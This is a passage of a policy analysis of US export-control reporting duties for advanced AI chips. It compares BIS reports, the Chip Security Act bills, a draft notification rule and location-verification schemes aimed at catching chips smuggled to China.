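Exporters file by email twice a year, within a month of the end of June or December.

The camera report appeals to people who worry about chips partly because thermal cameras, like AI servers, are valuable, have both civilian and military uses, and carry serial numbers. Filing is also clerical work that requires no judgement, because the exporter already knows every fact in the report. If soldiers or police recover a camera somewhere it should not be, BIS can look up the serial number and find the first foreign buyer.

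The rule would have serious gaps, though, if it were applied to chips unchanged. The exporter may name either the consignee or the end user, so when a sale goes through a distributor, BIS may learn only the distributor's name. Only exporters report, so the record stops at the first foreign sale. A camera shipped on 1 January need not appear in a report until 31 July, and seven months is a long time for goods that smugglers can repack in a day. The threshold also looks high. A hundred servers at the Georgia price would cost about $27 million, and BIS would have to guard against buyers who order 99 to avoid being reported.

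Two other sections of Part 743 are closer to a diversion report, because an event after the first transfer triggers them. BIS lets companies share certain advanced transistor and quantum technology with foreign employees under general licences. If an employee from a Country Group D:1 or D:5 country then leaves the company, the employer must tell BIS within 30 days and, if it knows, say whether the person is moving to one of those countries. As of March 2026, Part 743 did not require a similar report when a server leaves its data centre.

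### What foundries report about newer designers

The January 2025 foundry rule created the first Part 743 report aimed specifically at advanced AI chips. BIS had concluded that designers could misstate what a chip does and that foundries could not reliably detect this, sometimes because their contracts barred them from analysing the design file. BIS also wanted better reporting on newer customers, who might pose a higher risk.

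The report depends on whether the designer is "approved" or "authorized". An approved designer has applied to BIS, passed a review by a government committee and joined a published list. An authorized designer has not been approved but meets criteria in BIS's rule. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which BIS issued in April 2026, gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, an applicant may count as authorized for 180 days while it waits.

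A foundry must report every quarter on the actual or presumed 3A090.a chips it makes for authorized designers, except designers that are also approved. The quarters end in January, April, July and October, and each report is due within 30 days. BIS asks for the designer's name, address and contact, the product names and any known model numbers, and the number of chips sold. The first reports covered mid-January to the end of April 2025 and were due on 31 May.

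The foundry also attaches a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer, such as whether it lacks a website, whether it shares an address with a military facility, whether the quantity ordered is out of proportion to its size, and whether it is paying more than the market price or money is arriving from a country with no other part in the deal. The foundry must explain in writing how it resolved each "yes".

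The last column is unusual because BIS receives the foundry's reasons every three months and can disagree with them. Under the general guidance, a seller settles its doubts privately, and BIS sees them only if something goes wrong. Several of the questions, such as the one about payments from a third country, would also have been relevant in the smuggling cases.

But foundries fill in this form, not server makers or distributors, and they report on chip designers before the chip is built into anything. The report also covers only chips that the foundry sold. If a foundry reads a designer's answers and turns it away, the foundry has no sale to report, and the designer can try another foundry. This duty has the same gap as the red-flag guidance, even though the foundry has by then written down exactly the information BIS would want.

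### The five-country condition of November 2026

The newest duty extends to server sales. BIS imposed it on 19 November 2026 as a condition of the new licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries. The same rule separately controls data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

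The licence requirement does not apply to chips destined for a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the qualifying company must be the ultimate consignee or the end user, and the exporter, reexporter or transferor submits the report.

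The choice of who must report improves on the camera rule. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells to a distributor in Singapore, which sells to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company. The distributor is the reexporter on the second sale, so it has to report if it wants to ship without a licence. If the subsidiary later sells the servers to another American-owned company in Malaysia, that sale is an in-country transfer, and the subsidiary is the one that reports. In principle, BIS can use these reports to follow a server through several lawful owners, which it cannot do with export declarations.

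BIS directs sellers to its website for instructions on the report's contents and timing, under the heading "Exclusion Note Submission", and warns that the instructions may change. This lets BIS add missing fields, but a compliance officer's saved copy could be out of date within two months. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. They could ask whether BIS wants serial numbers and whether sellers must report before shipping, since the answers will largely determine how useful the reports are to investigators.

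Sellers have a stronger incentive to file this report than a Part 743 report. A seller that ships AI servers to Malaysia without meeting the reporting condition loses its exclusion and so has shipped without a required licence, while a camera exporter that fails to file under Part 743 has only broken a reporting rule. The seller has the same problem if the buyer later turns out not to be American-owned, and the duty to correct earlier statements would seem to apply to the report.

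The condition's weakness is that BIS will receive notifications only about American-owned buyers, which it has just decided are the least likely to divert chips. A seller would now need a licence to supply the Thai companies in the Georgia case, the Singapore companies or Super Micro's alleged customer in Southeast Asia. That may well be the right treatment for them, because BIS can refuse a licence application. But it means the condition doesn't test whether transaction notifications catch smugglers. If BIS sees few suspicious reports from the five countries, that may simply be because it exempted only the buyers it already trusted from licensing.

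The condition would also have missed the Houston case altogether, because that sale took place inside the United States.

### Two laws that do compel a report of a proposal

Two US rules, one of them in the EAR, already require reports of deals that never went through.

The first concerns foreign boycotts. US law bars American companies from joining boycotts that the United States does not support, above all the Arab League's boycott of Israel. A buyer might ask an American supplier to certify that its goods contain no Israeli parts. Under section 760.5 of the EAR, the supplier must, with some exceptions, report that request to BIS, even if it refused or the sale did not go ahead. The report names the requester and the countries involved, quotes the request and gives the supplier's response. It is due by the end of the month after the calendar quarter in which the request arrived, or a month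 later if the recipient is outside the United States.

BIS has also found a way to share what it learns. In March 2024 it began to publish a list of companies that others had reported for making boycott requests, so that an exporter can check a new customer against it. Had something similar existed for chips, the second server maker or distributor to hear from a suspicious buyer could have known about the first. (Smugglers who change the company name every few months would get around a list of company names, so it would need to include the people behind them.)

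The second rule covers weapons. The State Department's arms-export regulations forbid sales of military goods to embargoed countries without the department's approval. Under Section 126.1(e), anyone who knows or has reason to know of a proposed, final or actual sale to one of those countries must "immediately inform" the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls.

BIS based Country Group D:5 on the same list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. An American company that has reason to know of a proposed sale of missile parts to China must report it at once. It does not have to report a proposed sale of AI servers, although BIS has justified its controls on them partly by what they could do for the Chinese military. The arms rule is also not limited to sellers. If Congress or BIS adopted the same rule for chips, it could apply to the chip designer that failed to find the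 Thai end user, and perhaps to the storage company in Houston that photographed the Nvidia labels.

The arms rule is harder to apply than the boycott rule, though. A clerk can learn to recognise the wording of a boycott request, but to know of a proposed sale to China, somebody has to see through the buyer's story. The server maker in the Georgia case had noticed an associate's Chinese company and a missing Thai buyer. A cautious lawyer could argue either that this gave it "reason to know" of a proposed sale to China or that it was only grounds for unease, and a firm that did not want to report would choose the second interpretation.

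A duty for AI chips could avoid that argument by using the same kind of trigger as the boycott rule. The seller would report whenever it refused or cancelled an order because of a red flag it could not resolve. It would be recording a decision it had already made, without having to decide that the buyer was a smuggler. A firm could still evade the duty by attributing every refusal to price or stock, but Part 762 requires it to keep its compliance emails, which might contradict that explanation.

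### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who files | Trigger | Content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order refused over a red flag | Nobody | No reporting trigger | Seller keeps records if the inquiry looked likely to lead to a violation | None; records kept for five years |
| Export declaration | Exporter or its agent | Export from the US, generally above $2,500 or needing a licence | Parties, destination, value, quantity, classification, licence or exception | Before departure |
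| Correction of an earlier statement | Whoever made the statement | A material fact has changed | The change, in writing | Immediately |
| Voluntary self-disclosure | Firm that may have broken the rules | The firm's own choice | Account of the violation, with documents | Full account within 180 days of first notice |
| High-performance computer report | Exporter | Export above a performance threshold to Computer Tier 3 | End user, carrier, waybill, models, serial numbers, performance | End of the following month |
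| Thermal-camera report | Exporter | Export of more than 100 covered cameras to most of Country Group A:1 without an individual licence | Exporter, date, consignee or end user, models, quantities, serial numbers | Twice a year, within a month of the period's end |
| Foundry report | Foundry | Making 3A090.a chips, actual or presumed, for an authorized designer that is not also approved | Designer, products, quantities, 21-question vetting form | Quarterly, within 30 days |
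| Five-country condition | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Unlicensed shipment to a US-headquartered company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | See BIS's current online instructions | See BIS's current online instructions |
| Boycott report | US company that receives the request | Request to support an unsanctioned boycott, even if refused | Requester, countries, wording, response | End of the month after the quarter; one month more if received abroad |
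| Arms-sale report | Any person | Knowledge, or reason to know, of a proposed or actual sale to an embargoed country | The sale or proposal | Immediately |

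## What would the proposed notification rules require?

Of the reports that sellers must file today, only those required by the five-country condition could track a server from one foreign owner to the next, and that condition covers only American-owned buyers. Grunewald and Fist drafted a new § 743.7 of the EAR that would cover other buyers as well. The draft is about a page long and modelled on the thermal-camera report. They think BIS could adopt it without new powers or more money.

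### The draft rule, clause by clause

The duty would apply when more than 100 items classified under 4A090 change location or owner within any three-month period, and the change involves a foreign place or company. That classification covers a card carrying a single chip but not a bare chip. A designer that sent bare chips to a server factory in Taiwan would therefore not have to report the shipment, and BIS's record of a machine would start with the server maker.

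The draft covers changes of ownership, but its limit to foreign places and companies leaves out the domestic sale in the Houston case. The first reportable event would have been the export, and the smugglers would have had to report it themselves. To get a report from the original seller, BIS would need a rule that also covered large domestic sales.

The owner before the transfer must make sure that BIS gets the report. The owner emails BIS the purchase order, if there is one, and a spreadsheet that gives for each item:

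- its serial number, product name and classification, and whether the owner has declared it lost;
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner;
- the same details for whoever owns or runs the place where the item is going;
- the dates on which the owner expects the transaction to begin and end.

A seller of advanced AI chips would have to name both the buyer and the operator of the site due to receive them. If a trading company in Bangkok bought 200 servers, BIS would learn which data centre was supposed to receive them and could call it.

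Grunewald and Fist also define the serial number as the most tamper-resistant identifier that someone can inspect on the device. A number stored in the electronics would be much harder to move than the stickers in the Super Micro case. But if the item is a server, one number may cover eight chips, and BIS couldn't tell from it whether the chips were still inside.

The report is due by the last day of the month after the transfer. A seller that hands over servers on 1 March can wait until 30 April, 60 days later. (Elsewhere in their paper, Grunewald and Fist give the deadline as "within a month", which is true only for transfers at the very end of a month.) This is faster than the camera rule, which allows up to seven months, but still slow for this trade. For the alleged burst of Super Micro shipments in April and May 2025, the first reports would have been due on 31 May and the rest on 30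 June, after the burst was over.

BIS could instead require the report before shipment, as it does with export declarations. The draft's request for *expected* dates would make more sense in a report filed before shipment than in one that may arrive two months late.

Some of the wording also needs fixing. The clause on contents applies to "each export", and the clause on timing covers "exports made on or after" a starting date. Under the EAR, an export leaves the United States, so a reseller in Malaysia could argue that its sale to another Malaysian company is a change of ownership but not an export, and that it has nothing to file. Replacing "export" with "transfer" would fix this. The spreadsheet has a column for lost items, but no clause requires an owner to file when it discovers a loss.

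The two definitions determine how many reports BIS would get. A location change is any move from one physical address to another, even between two buildings of the same company. Taken literally, this means that a server shipped from a factory to a forwarder's warehouse, then to an airport and then to a data centre changes location three times. BIS would have to say whether it wants three reports or one for that trip.

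An ownership change includes sales, gifts, transfers between affiliates and some mergers, whether or not the item moves. It excludes loans and leases. If a Malaysian company leased 500 servers to a Chinese customer and left them where they were, neither the owner nor the location would change, so nobody would have to report the lease. If the servers moved to another building under the lease, the owner would have to report the new address to BIS, but the form has no field for the company that will use them.

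### What counts as one item?

The threshold is a number of items, and an item can contain one chip or many. A shipment of 100 single-chip cards contains 100 chips, while 100 eight-chip servers contain 800. Nvidia also sells racks of 72 chips, so if a rack counts as one item, a company could move 7,200 chips in a quarter without telling anyone.

The threshold can be tested against Grunewald and Fist's own smuggling model, which includes a route through small vendors that each sell an average of 17 to 1,000 controlled chips a month.

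| Chips sold a month | Chips in three months | Report due if each card is an item? | Report due if each eight-chip server is an item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 51 | No (51 items) | No (about 6 items) |
| 34 | 102 | Yes (102 items) | No (about 13 items) |
| 270 | 810 | Yes (810 items) | Yes (101 items) |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes (3,000 items) | Yes (375 items) |

A vendor of cards would cross the threshold at 34 chips a month and a vendor of servers at about 270. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year per vendor, or about 17 a month, which is below the threshold for either type of vendor.

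The threshold works much better against the other route in the model, in which a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia orders between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and sends some of them to China. Even the smallest of these companies would buy 2,500 chips a quarter, or about 312 servers. Grunewald and Fist thought this route less likely, giving a 75% chance that small vendors were the only major route in 2024 and a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes. The largest cases since then, Super Micro and Megaspeed, look more like the cloud-company route, although large cases are easier to notice.

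The draft doesn't specify which transfers BIS would add together, and this greatly affects which sales must be reported. If BIS adds up everything a seller transfers abroad, a large server maker would pass 100 items almost at once and would then have to report even the sale of a single server. The small vendor's supplies would already be in the database, under the name of whoever bought them from the maker. If BIS counts each customer separately, a buyer could take 100 servers a quarter from each of two makers without either having to report.

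The three-month window also conflicts with the reporting deadline. If a distributor sells 60 servers in January and 60 in March, it passes the threshold only in March. But the report on the January sale was due at the end of February, when the distributor had no reason to think it owed one.

BIS could avoid the problem of whether to count cards, servers or racks by setting the threshold in computing power, as it does in its remote-access rule. One hundred H200s have an aggregate TPP of 1,584,000. A threshold at that level would catch the same amount of hardware however the seller packaged it.

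### When the smuggler has to file

Suppose a server maker sells 200 servers to a company in Thailand and reports the sale. If the Thai company then ships them to Shenzhen, the rule requires that company, as the owner before the transfer, to report the transfer to BIS. It will presumably file no report or a false one.

BIS cannot directly detect a missing report. Its database would show 200 servers in Thailand whether or not the company was actually running them there. BIS would need other evidence that conflicts with the database, such as a repair request from Shenzhen, an empty hall where the servers should be, or a serial number in a photograph on a Chinese marketplace. It could then look up the last reported owner and ask that company for an explanation. Sometimes the reports would conflict with each other. A reseller might report selling more servers than anyone had reported selling to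 it, or two companies might claim the same serial number.

Failing to report would itself be a violation, so BIS would only have to prove that a company no longer had the servers and had not reported it, not who took them to China. Grunewald and Fist expect this to make small foreign distributors comply, because BIS can fine them, put them on the Entity List and advise Nvidia to cut them off. Those penalties are a serious threat to a distributor that plans to stay in business, but much less so to a shell company that a smuggler registered recently and intends to abandon. For such a company, BIS would have to rely on the report from the honest seller above it in the supply chain.

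### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could supply the conflicting fact without waiting for a lucky photograph. In the version that Grunewald and Fist favour, a trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a query and times the reply. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

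Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The chip also has to prove its identity, for example by signing the reply with a secret key. Otherwise, any computer in Singapore could reply in its place.

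A fast reply can show that a chip is not in China, but a slow one reveals very little about its location, because network congestion can delay a reply from Malaysia just as distance can delay one from Shenzhen. The test is also weaker near the border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time.

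Grunewald and Fist suggest that chip designers add the feature through a firmware update and ask buyers to verify their chips within a month of shipment, then regularly afterwards. If a large batch went missing, the designer would investigate and inform BIS. The owner decides whether a chip responds, and the designer learns only its approximate location. This protects the owner's privacy but also lets a smuggler stop responding, so the scheme depends on someone being required to explain why chips have stopped responding.

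Transaction notifications and location checks would make each other more useful. If a chip stops responding to location checks, a notification on file lets BIS start with the last reported owner instead of asking the maker, then the distributor, then the reseller. Without location checks, a false or outdated entry can stay in BIS's database for years.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress have proposed a reporting duty based on location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House bill, H.R. 3447, a week later. The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location-verification mechanism on every covered chip or server before it goes abroad.

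Within the same 180 days, the department would have to create a duty to report diversion. Anyone who had received a licence or other authorisation for a covered product would have to report "promptly" to the head of BIS on obtaining credible information that the product:

- is somewhere other than the location given in the application;
- has gone to a user other than the one named there;
- has suffered tampering or attempted tampering, including attempts to fake its location.

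The proposed notification duty would fill the gap that General Prohibition 10 leaves. A server maker that sold a machine under a licence for Thailand and then got a repair request for it from Shenzhen would have to tell BIS. The duty would also settle whether a seller must correct an old statement after a resale, because the bill covers a product that has moved since the licence application.

The bill does not define "credible information". A repair request with a matching serial number should qualify. A rival's accusation that a customer is reselling to China might not, and a single missed location check almost certainly would not, since a broken cable could also cause one. The standard seems lower than "knowledge" under the EAR, but a firm that wanted to avoid reporting could always decide that the information was not quite credible. Commerce could prevent much of this by listing events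 that count, such as a service request from an embargoed country or 30 days without a signal from any chip in a consignment.

The choice of who must report is a larger weakness. The duty would not apply to a reseller that bought servers inside Thailand without a licence, or to a data-centre operator who noticed that a row of machines was missing. The bill also defines diversion by comparison with a licence application, so it barely covers sales that didn't require one. When the bill was introduced, most sales to Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore fell into that group. BIS has since introduced a licence requirement for those countries, which makes the Senate's duty much broader than it was in 2025, even though its text hasn't changed.

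Huizenga's bill has moved a long way from the Senate's. An August 2025 version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) already gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days to require the mechanisms. In June 2026 he offered a fuller text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It differs from the Senate bill on nearly every point that affects reporting:

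| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty to report? | Yes | Only if Commerce chooses to include one |
| Trigger | Credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | A mechanism fails to confirm that the product has not gone to a "destination of concern", or there is evidence of tampering |
| Who reports | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | Commerce decides after public consultation |
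| Time to create the duty | 180 days | One year |
| What counts as a mechanism | One that verifies location | Location pings, on-site audits, attestations by trusted companies, or other methods |
| Who supplies data for an official record of chips | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | Anyone in design, manufacture, sale, distribution, physical security or export |

The June trigger better fits what location checks can establish. A check can confirm that a chip is not in China but can rarely prove that it is. Under the amendment, a lack of confirmation is enough to require a report once the owner has had reasonable time to repair the fault, so a smuggler who unplugs the chips would trigger one. Under the Senate's wording, the seller could wait for positive information that might never come. However, the amendment would also produce many more false alarms from chips in storage, under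 repair or behind strict firewalls.

The June trigger is narrower in another respect, because a destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds. If servers licensed for one Malaysian data centre turned up in a different one, the Senate bill would require a report but the amendment would not. Smugglers often move goods in stages, so there might be no chance to stop them after that first unexplained move.

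The reporting duty became optional between March and June 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The trigger is the same in that version, but the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement. In the June text, the rule "may include" one, so the Commerce Department could comply without ever requiring a report.

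### Is location checking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from a report by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account.

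Foster has an interest in the answer, so his account is modest evidence. Both statements may also be true. A company can add a timed reply to its firmware and still not know how often a million chips in hundreds of data centres will fail the check for innocent reasons. A trial on chips already in service would show the false-alarm rate, which determines whether a reporting rule is workable. If 1% of 500,000 chips failed each month, somebody would have to explain 5,000 failures.

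Huizenga answered part of the industry's objection by accepting audits and attestations in place of pings. An American cloud company with secure control of its servers could periodically certify that they were all there. That is probably good enough for a large American firm, and it spares Commerce a dispute about technology. But Super Micro's alleged conspirators are accused of using replicas to defeat audits. Those allegations support Rehman's objection that the text calls only for "periodic" audits. She argues that inspectors should arrive at random or on very short notice, so that nobody has time to move things.

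Rehman, who notes that she has no legal background, also thinks the deadlines are far too long. If Congress enacted the one-year deadline in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and improved ones could take about four years. In defence of the deadlines, Commerce may act sooner, and under the June text it would spend the first 210 days studying cost and security before choosing a mechanism. Under the Senate bill, it would have to require location checks within 180 days and would study additional mechanisms later. Some delay is reasonable because a badly designed check could give attackers a way into a data centre. A year is harder to defend for the reports, because reporting a suspicious repair request needs no new technology.

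The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, any other mechanism that limits what a chip can do, or a hardware change, though some opponents fear that location checks will lead to remote shutdown. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

Supporters expect sellers to benefit in return. The Senate bill's opening findings suggest that verified chips could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. This is plausible because BIS has less reason to refuse a licence when it can check on the chips afterwards. But neither text requires BIS to relax its controls, so for now sellers would take on the duty with no guarantee of a benefit.

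### Where the bills stand

As of 8 December 2026, neither bill had become law. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee when Cotton introduced it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, a bill-tracking page on wtfvote.us.

The defence bill is now the most likely route for the Chip Security Act to become law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, and Congress was on track to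 pass them within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to* (2026).

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the measure as new requirements for businesses to track their chips, which is not the same as reporting on them. The committee's March text would require BIS to write a reporting rule within a year, while the June amendment would only permit it to write one.

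### Registries and boxes that never arrive

A registry is a standing list of chips and their current holders, which notifications keep up to date. Grunewald and Fist describe § 743.7 as a leaner version of a scheme in their October 2023 paper, and then-Senator Mitt Romney mentioned a similar idea at a hearing in April 2024. Both versions of the Chip Security Act would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered product. Rehman thinks this should be compulsory, because a complete record could help verify compliance with a future treaty as well as catch smugglers.

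The registry would start out incomplete because, under § 743.7, a server already abroad would enter it only when the server next moved or changed hands. Chips that smugglers had already taken to China would never enter it, and if a law-abiding data centre operator kept its servers for five years, they might not enter it until the operator scrapped them. BIS could fill part of this gap by asking each foreign owner for a one-time inventory at the start, but the draft does not provide for one.

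In *Chip Export Control*, Harithas (2024) divides smuggling into procurement, evasion of customs, exit from the port and transshipment, and argues that investigators can do little once goods have entered a chain of foreign ports. He therefore proposes that BIS approve logistics firms in advance and that each seller assign an approved firm to the goods at the point of sale. If the goods did not reach that firm within a set period of two to four weeks, the firm would tell BIS in its next monthly report, and BIS could spot-check the vendor.

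This plan is attractive because the reporting company has no stake in the sale and needs no judgement to say whether the consignment arrived. It also catches small quantities. Harithas calculates that 609 H100s fit in one small freight box, which would be worth $24 million at his price of about $40,000 each. But because the reports would be monthly and follow a four-week wait, BIS might not hear of a missing box for two months. By then the box would be in the foreign ports where Harithas thinks the trail is lost. Daily electronic reports would solve that problem.

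The known cases also raise difficulties for the plan. In Houston, the seller thought the sale was domestic, so no export firm would have been expecting the boxes. The logistics firm that allegedly repacked Super Micro's servers would have had no missing shipment to report, and only the approval process could have kept that firm out.

### Which duty would each proposal create?

| Proposal | Transaction notification | Diversion report | Suspicious-order report |
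|---|---|---|---|
| Draft § 743.7 | Yes, above 100 items in three months | Only a field for lost items | No |
| Senate bill | Only if Commerce decides to keep a record | Yes, on credible information | No |
| Huizenga's amendment | Only if Commerce decides to keep a record | Only if Commerce includes it in the final rule | No |
| Harithas's logistics reports | No | Yes, for goods that fail to reach the approved firm | No |

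The last column is empty because each proposal applies only once somebody has sold, moved or delivered a product. In the Georgia case no server changed hands, so § 743.7 would not have applied. Nobody had a missing chip to report under either version of the Chip Security Act, and no logistics firm was expecting a shipment.

Grunewald and Fist come closest to proposing that chip companies report customers who fail due diligence. They urge companies to share their due-diligence plans with BIS in confidence, but a plan describes how a company checks its customers and wouldn't identify those who failed. The whistleblower rewards they propose might lead an employee to name such a customer, but reporting would be voluntary.

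A suspicious-order rule would need several provisions that none of these drafts includes. It would need a trigger, such as a seller's refusal of an order over an unresolved red flag, and a deadline measured in days, because the buyer may already be talking to another seller. It would also have to specify whether the seller may tell the buyer about the report, protect sellers that report innocent customers in good faith, and give BIS authority to warn other sellers.

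## What information do regulators need, and can they use it?

An investigator who suspects that somebody has diverted a server wants to know where it is, who owns it, who controls that owner, who uses it, and whether the buyer's account is true. The proposed notification rules would mostly help with the first two questions. Banks, power companies, cloud operators and repair desks have much of the evidence on the other three.

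| Question | Useful data | Who holds it | How easily can a smuggler fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Serial number | Server maker; anyone standing at the machine | Easily on a sticker, with difficulty in the electronics |
| Where is it? | Consignee and site | Seller, forwarder, site operator | Easily, unless the site operator has to confirm it |
| Who owns it? | Purchase order and invoice | Buyer and seller | Easily, if the same people run both companies |
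| Who controls the owner? | Beneficial owners | The company, its bank, sometimes a government register | Easily, through stand-in shareholders |
| Who uses it? | Customer accounts | Cloud operator | Fairly easily, by renting through another company |
| Is the story true? | Source of payment | Banks; the seller sees only the last account | Easily to the seller, less easily to the banks |
| Is the story true? | Power and cooling at the site | Power company, site operator | Easily on a lease, with difficulty at a substation |
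| Is the story true? | Repair and warranty requests | Server maker, chip designer | Smugglers have no reason to fake one, but can avoid making any |

A list of serial numbers makes an inspection much less work, because the inspector can check a random sample. Suppose a buyer claims to have 2,000 servers but has sent a tenth of them to China. An inspector picks 30 numbers at random from the seller's list and asks to see those machines. The chance that all 30 are there is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the buyer has sent away a fifth of the servers, the chance is about 0.1%. The buyer must not learn the 30 numbers in advance, and the inspector should read them from the running machines rather than from stickers, which can come off.

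Purchase orders are easy to forge, but even a genuine one can be revealing. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis 2026) describes a Florida case in which a company called Janford Realtor handled 400 Nvidia A100 chips on their way to China. A supplier could question why an estate agent wanted data-centre processors without any forensic skill. The company's bank could also see that it received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

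Checking the buyer's power supply is probably the best way to verify a large order, because a buyer can easily forge a lease but not a grid connection. However, a meter reading shows that machines are running but not which ones, so a data center full of older servers would also pass.

Repair requests are useful because the smuggler's customer has its own reasons to send them. A careful smuggler will tell customers to use an independent repair shop instead. But large server fleets have a small, steady number of part failures, so it is worth calling a buyer of 1,000 servers that never asks for a replacement.

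None of this shows who uses a chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the user of a chip in Singapore might be an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Only the company renting out the computing time is likely to know which.

### A false end user

In an invented example, a distributor in Singapore reports selling 400 eight-chip servers to a Malaysian company, Merbok Compute Sdn. Bhd., for a rented hall in Johor. The servers need about 10 kilowatts each, or about 4 megawatts in total. The hall's operator says it can supply 6 megawatts to computing equipment. So far, the purchase looks sensible, and the hall has enough spare power for Merbok to add more servers.

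Malaysian customs records list 900 servers that Merbok imported in the same six months. The hall doesn't appear in them because Merbok gave its registered office as the delivery address. By themselves, the records are consistent with a busy importer. An analyst who compares them with the distributor's report will find that 500 of those servers came from other suppliers, but many honest companies buy from more than one supplier.

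The problem is visible only when someone combines all three sources. The distributor's report connects Merbok to the hall, the customs records give the total number of servers, and the operator's figure limits how many can run there. Nine hundred servers need 9 megawatts. At least 300 of them, worth about $80 million at the price in the Georgia case, cannot be running in the hall, although Merbok told every supplier that it was the end user.

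Merbok may have an innocent explanation, such as a second hall or a delayed grid connection that has left servers in storage. But BIS can now get the serial numbers of the other 300 servers from the suppliers and then ask where they are.

Merbok could also have imported the servers through three companies, none of which bought enough on its own to overload the hall. BIS would then have to add up the reports by site instead of by buyer, which is a good reason to require the site's address in every report. If the three companies named three halls they had never rented, BIS would have to contact the halls' operators to learn that the addresses were false.

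BIS would receive only one of these three records under draft § 743.7. It would have to ask Malaysia for the customs records, or buy them if a trade-data company sold them. It could also ask the operator, but the operator could decline to answer.

### Who controls the owner?

A company's beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control it, even if the share register lists someone else. They are hard to identify, as BIS's Affiliates Rule illustrates.

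BIS's Entity List restricts companies by name, so a listed company could keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. To stop this, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, which extends the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later, after a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 and has yet to consider the public's comments on the rule. Sellers therefore don't know whether they will need data on their customers' ownership in January.

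Ownership is easy to miscalculate under the Affiliates Rule, which works like the Treasury's test for companies with sanctioned owners. Suppose one listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 30% of a Malaysian buyer, and a second listed company owns another 25% of the buyer directly. The holding company is itself restricted because a listed company owns more than half of it, so its whole 30% counts. Adding the 25% gives 55%, so the buyer is restricted. Someone who multiplied the first two stakes would count only 18% instead of 30%, get a total of 43%, and wrongly conclude that the buyer is not restricted.

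To get that right, a seller needs to know every shareholder at every level and check each of them against the lists, then do both again whenever shares change hands. Companies in Singapore must keep a register of the people who control them, but the public can't search it. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. Even where a register exists, a stand-in shareholder can hide the real owner, and owners can set their stakes at 49%. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on chipmaking equipment by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese companies obscure their identities to keep getting US technology.

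The ultimate-parent test for advanced AI chips already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, whatever happens in January. The Affiliates Rule would add two kinds of buyer. One is a company that belongs to a listed firm based outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. The other is a company with several listed owners but no single parent, such as a Malaysian company in which three listed Chinese firms hold 20% each.

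Unlike a distributor in Penang, BIS can subpoena records, ask foreign governments for help and draw on intelligence. It would make more sense for sellers to report what a buyer told them about its owners, with registration numbers, and for BIS to work out who is behind the company. This arrangement helps the seller only if BIS sends back an answer.

### Money and people

BIS head Kessler told a House committee in July that enforcement staff were "overburdened, with more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", though the budget he was defending would only roughly double it.

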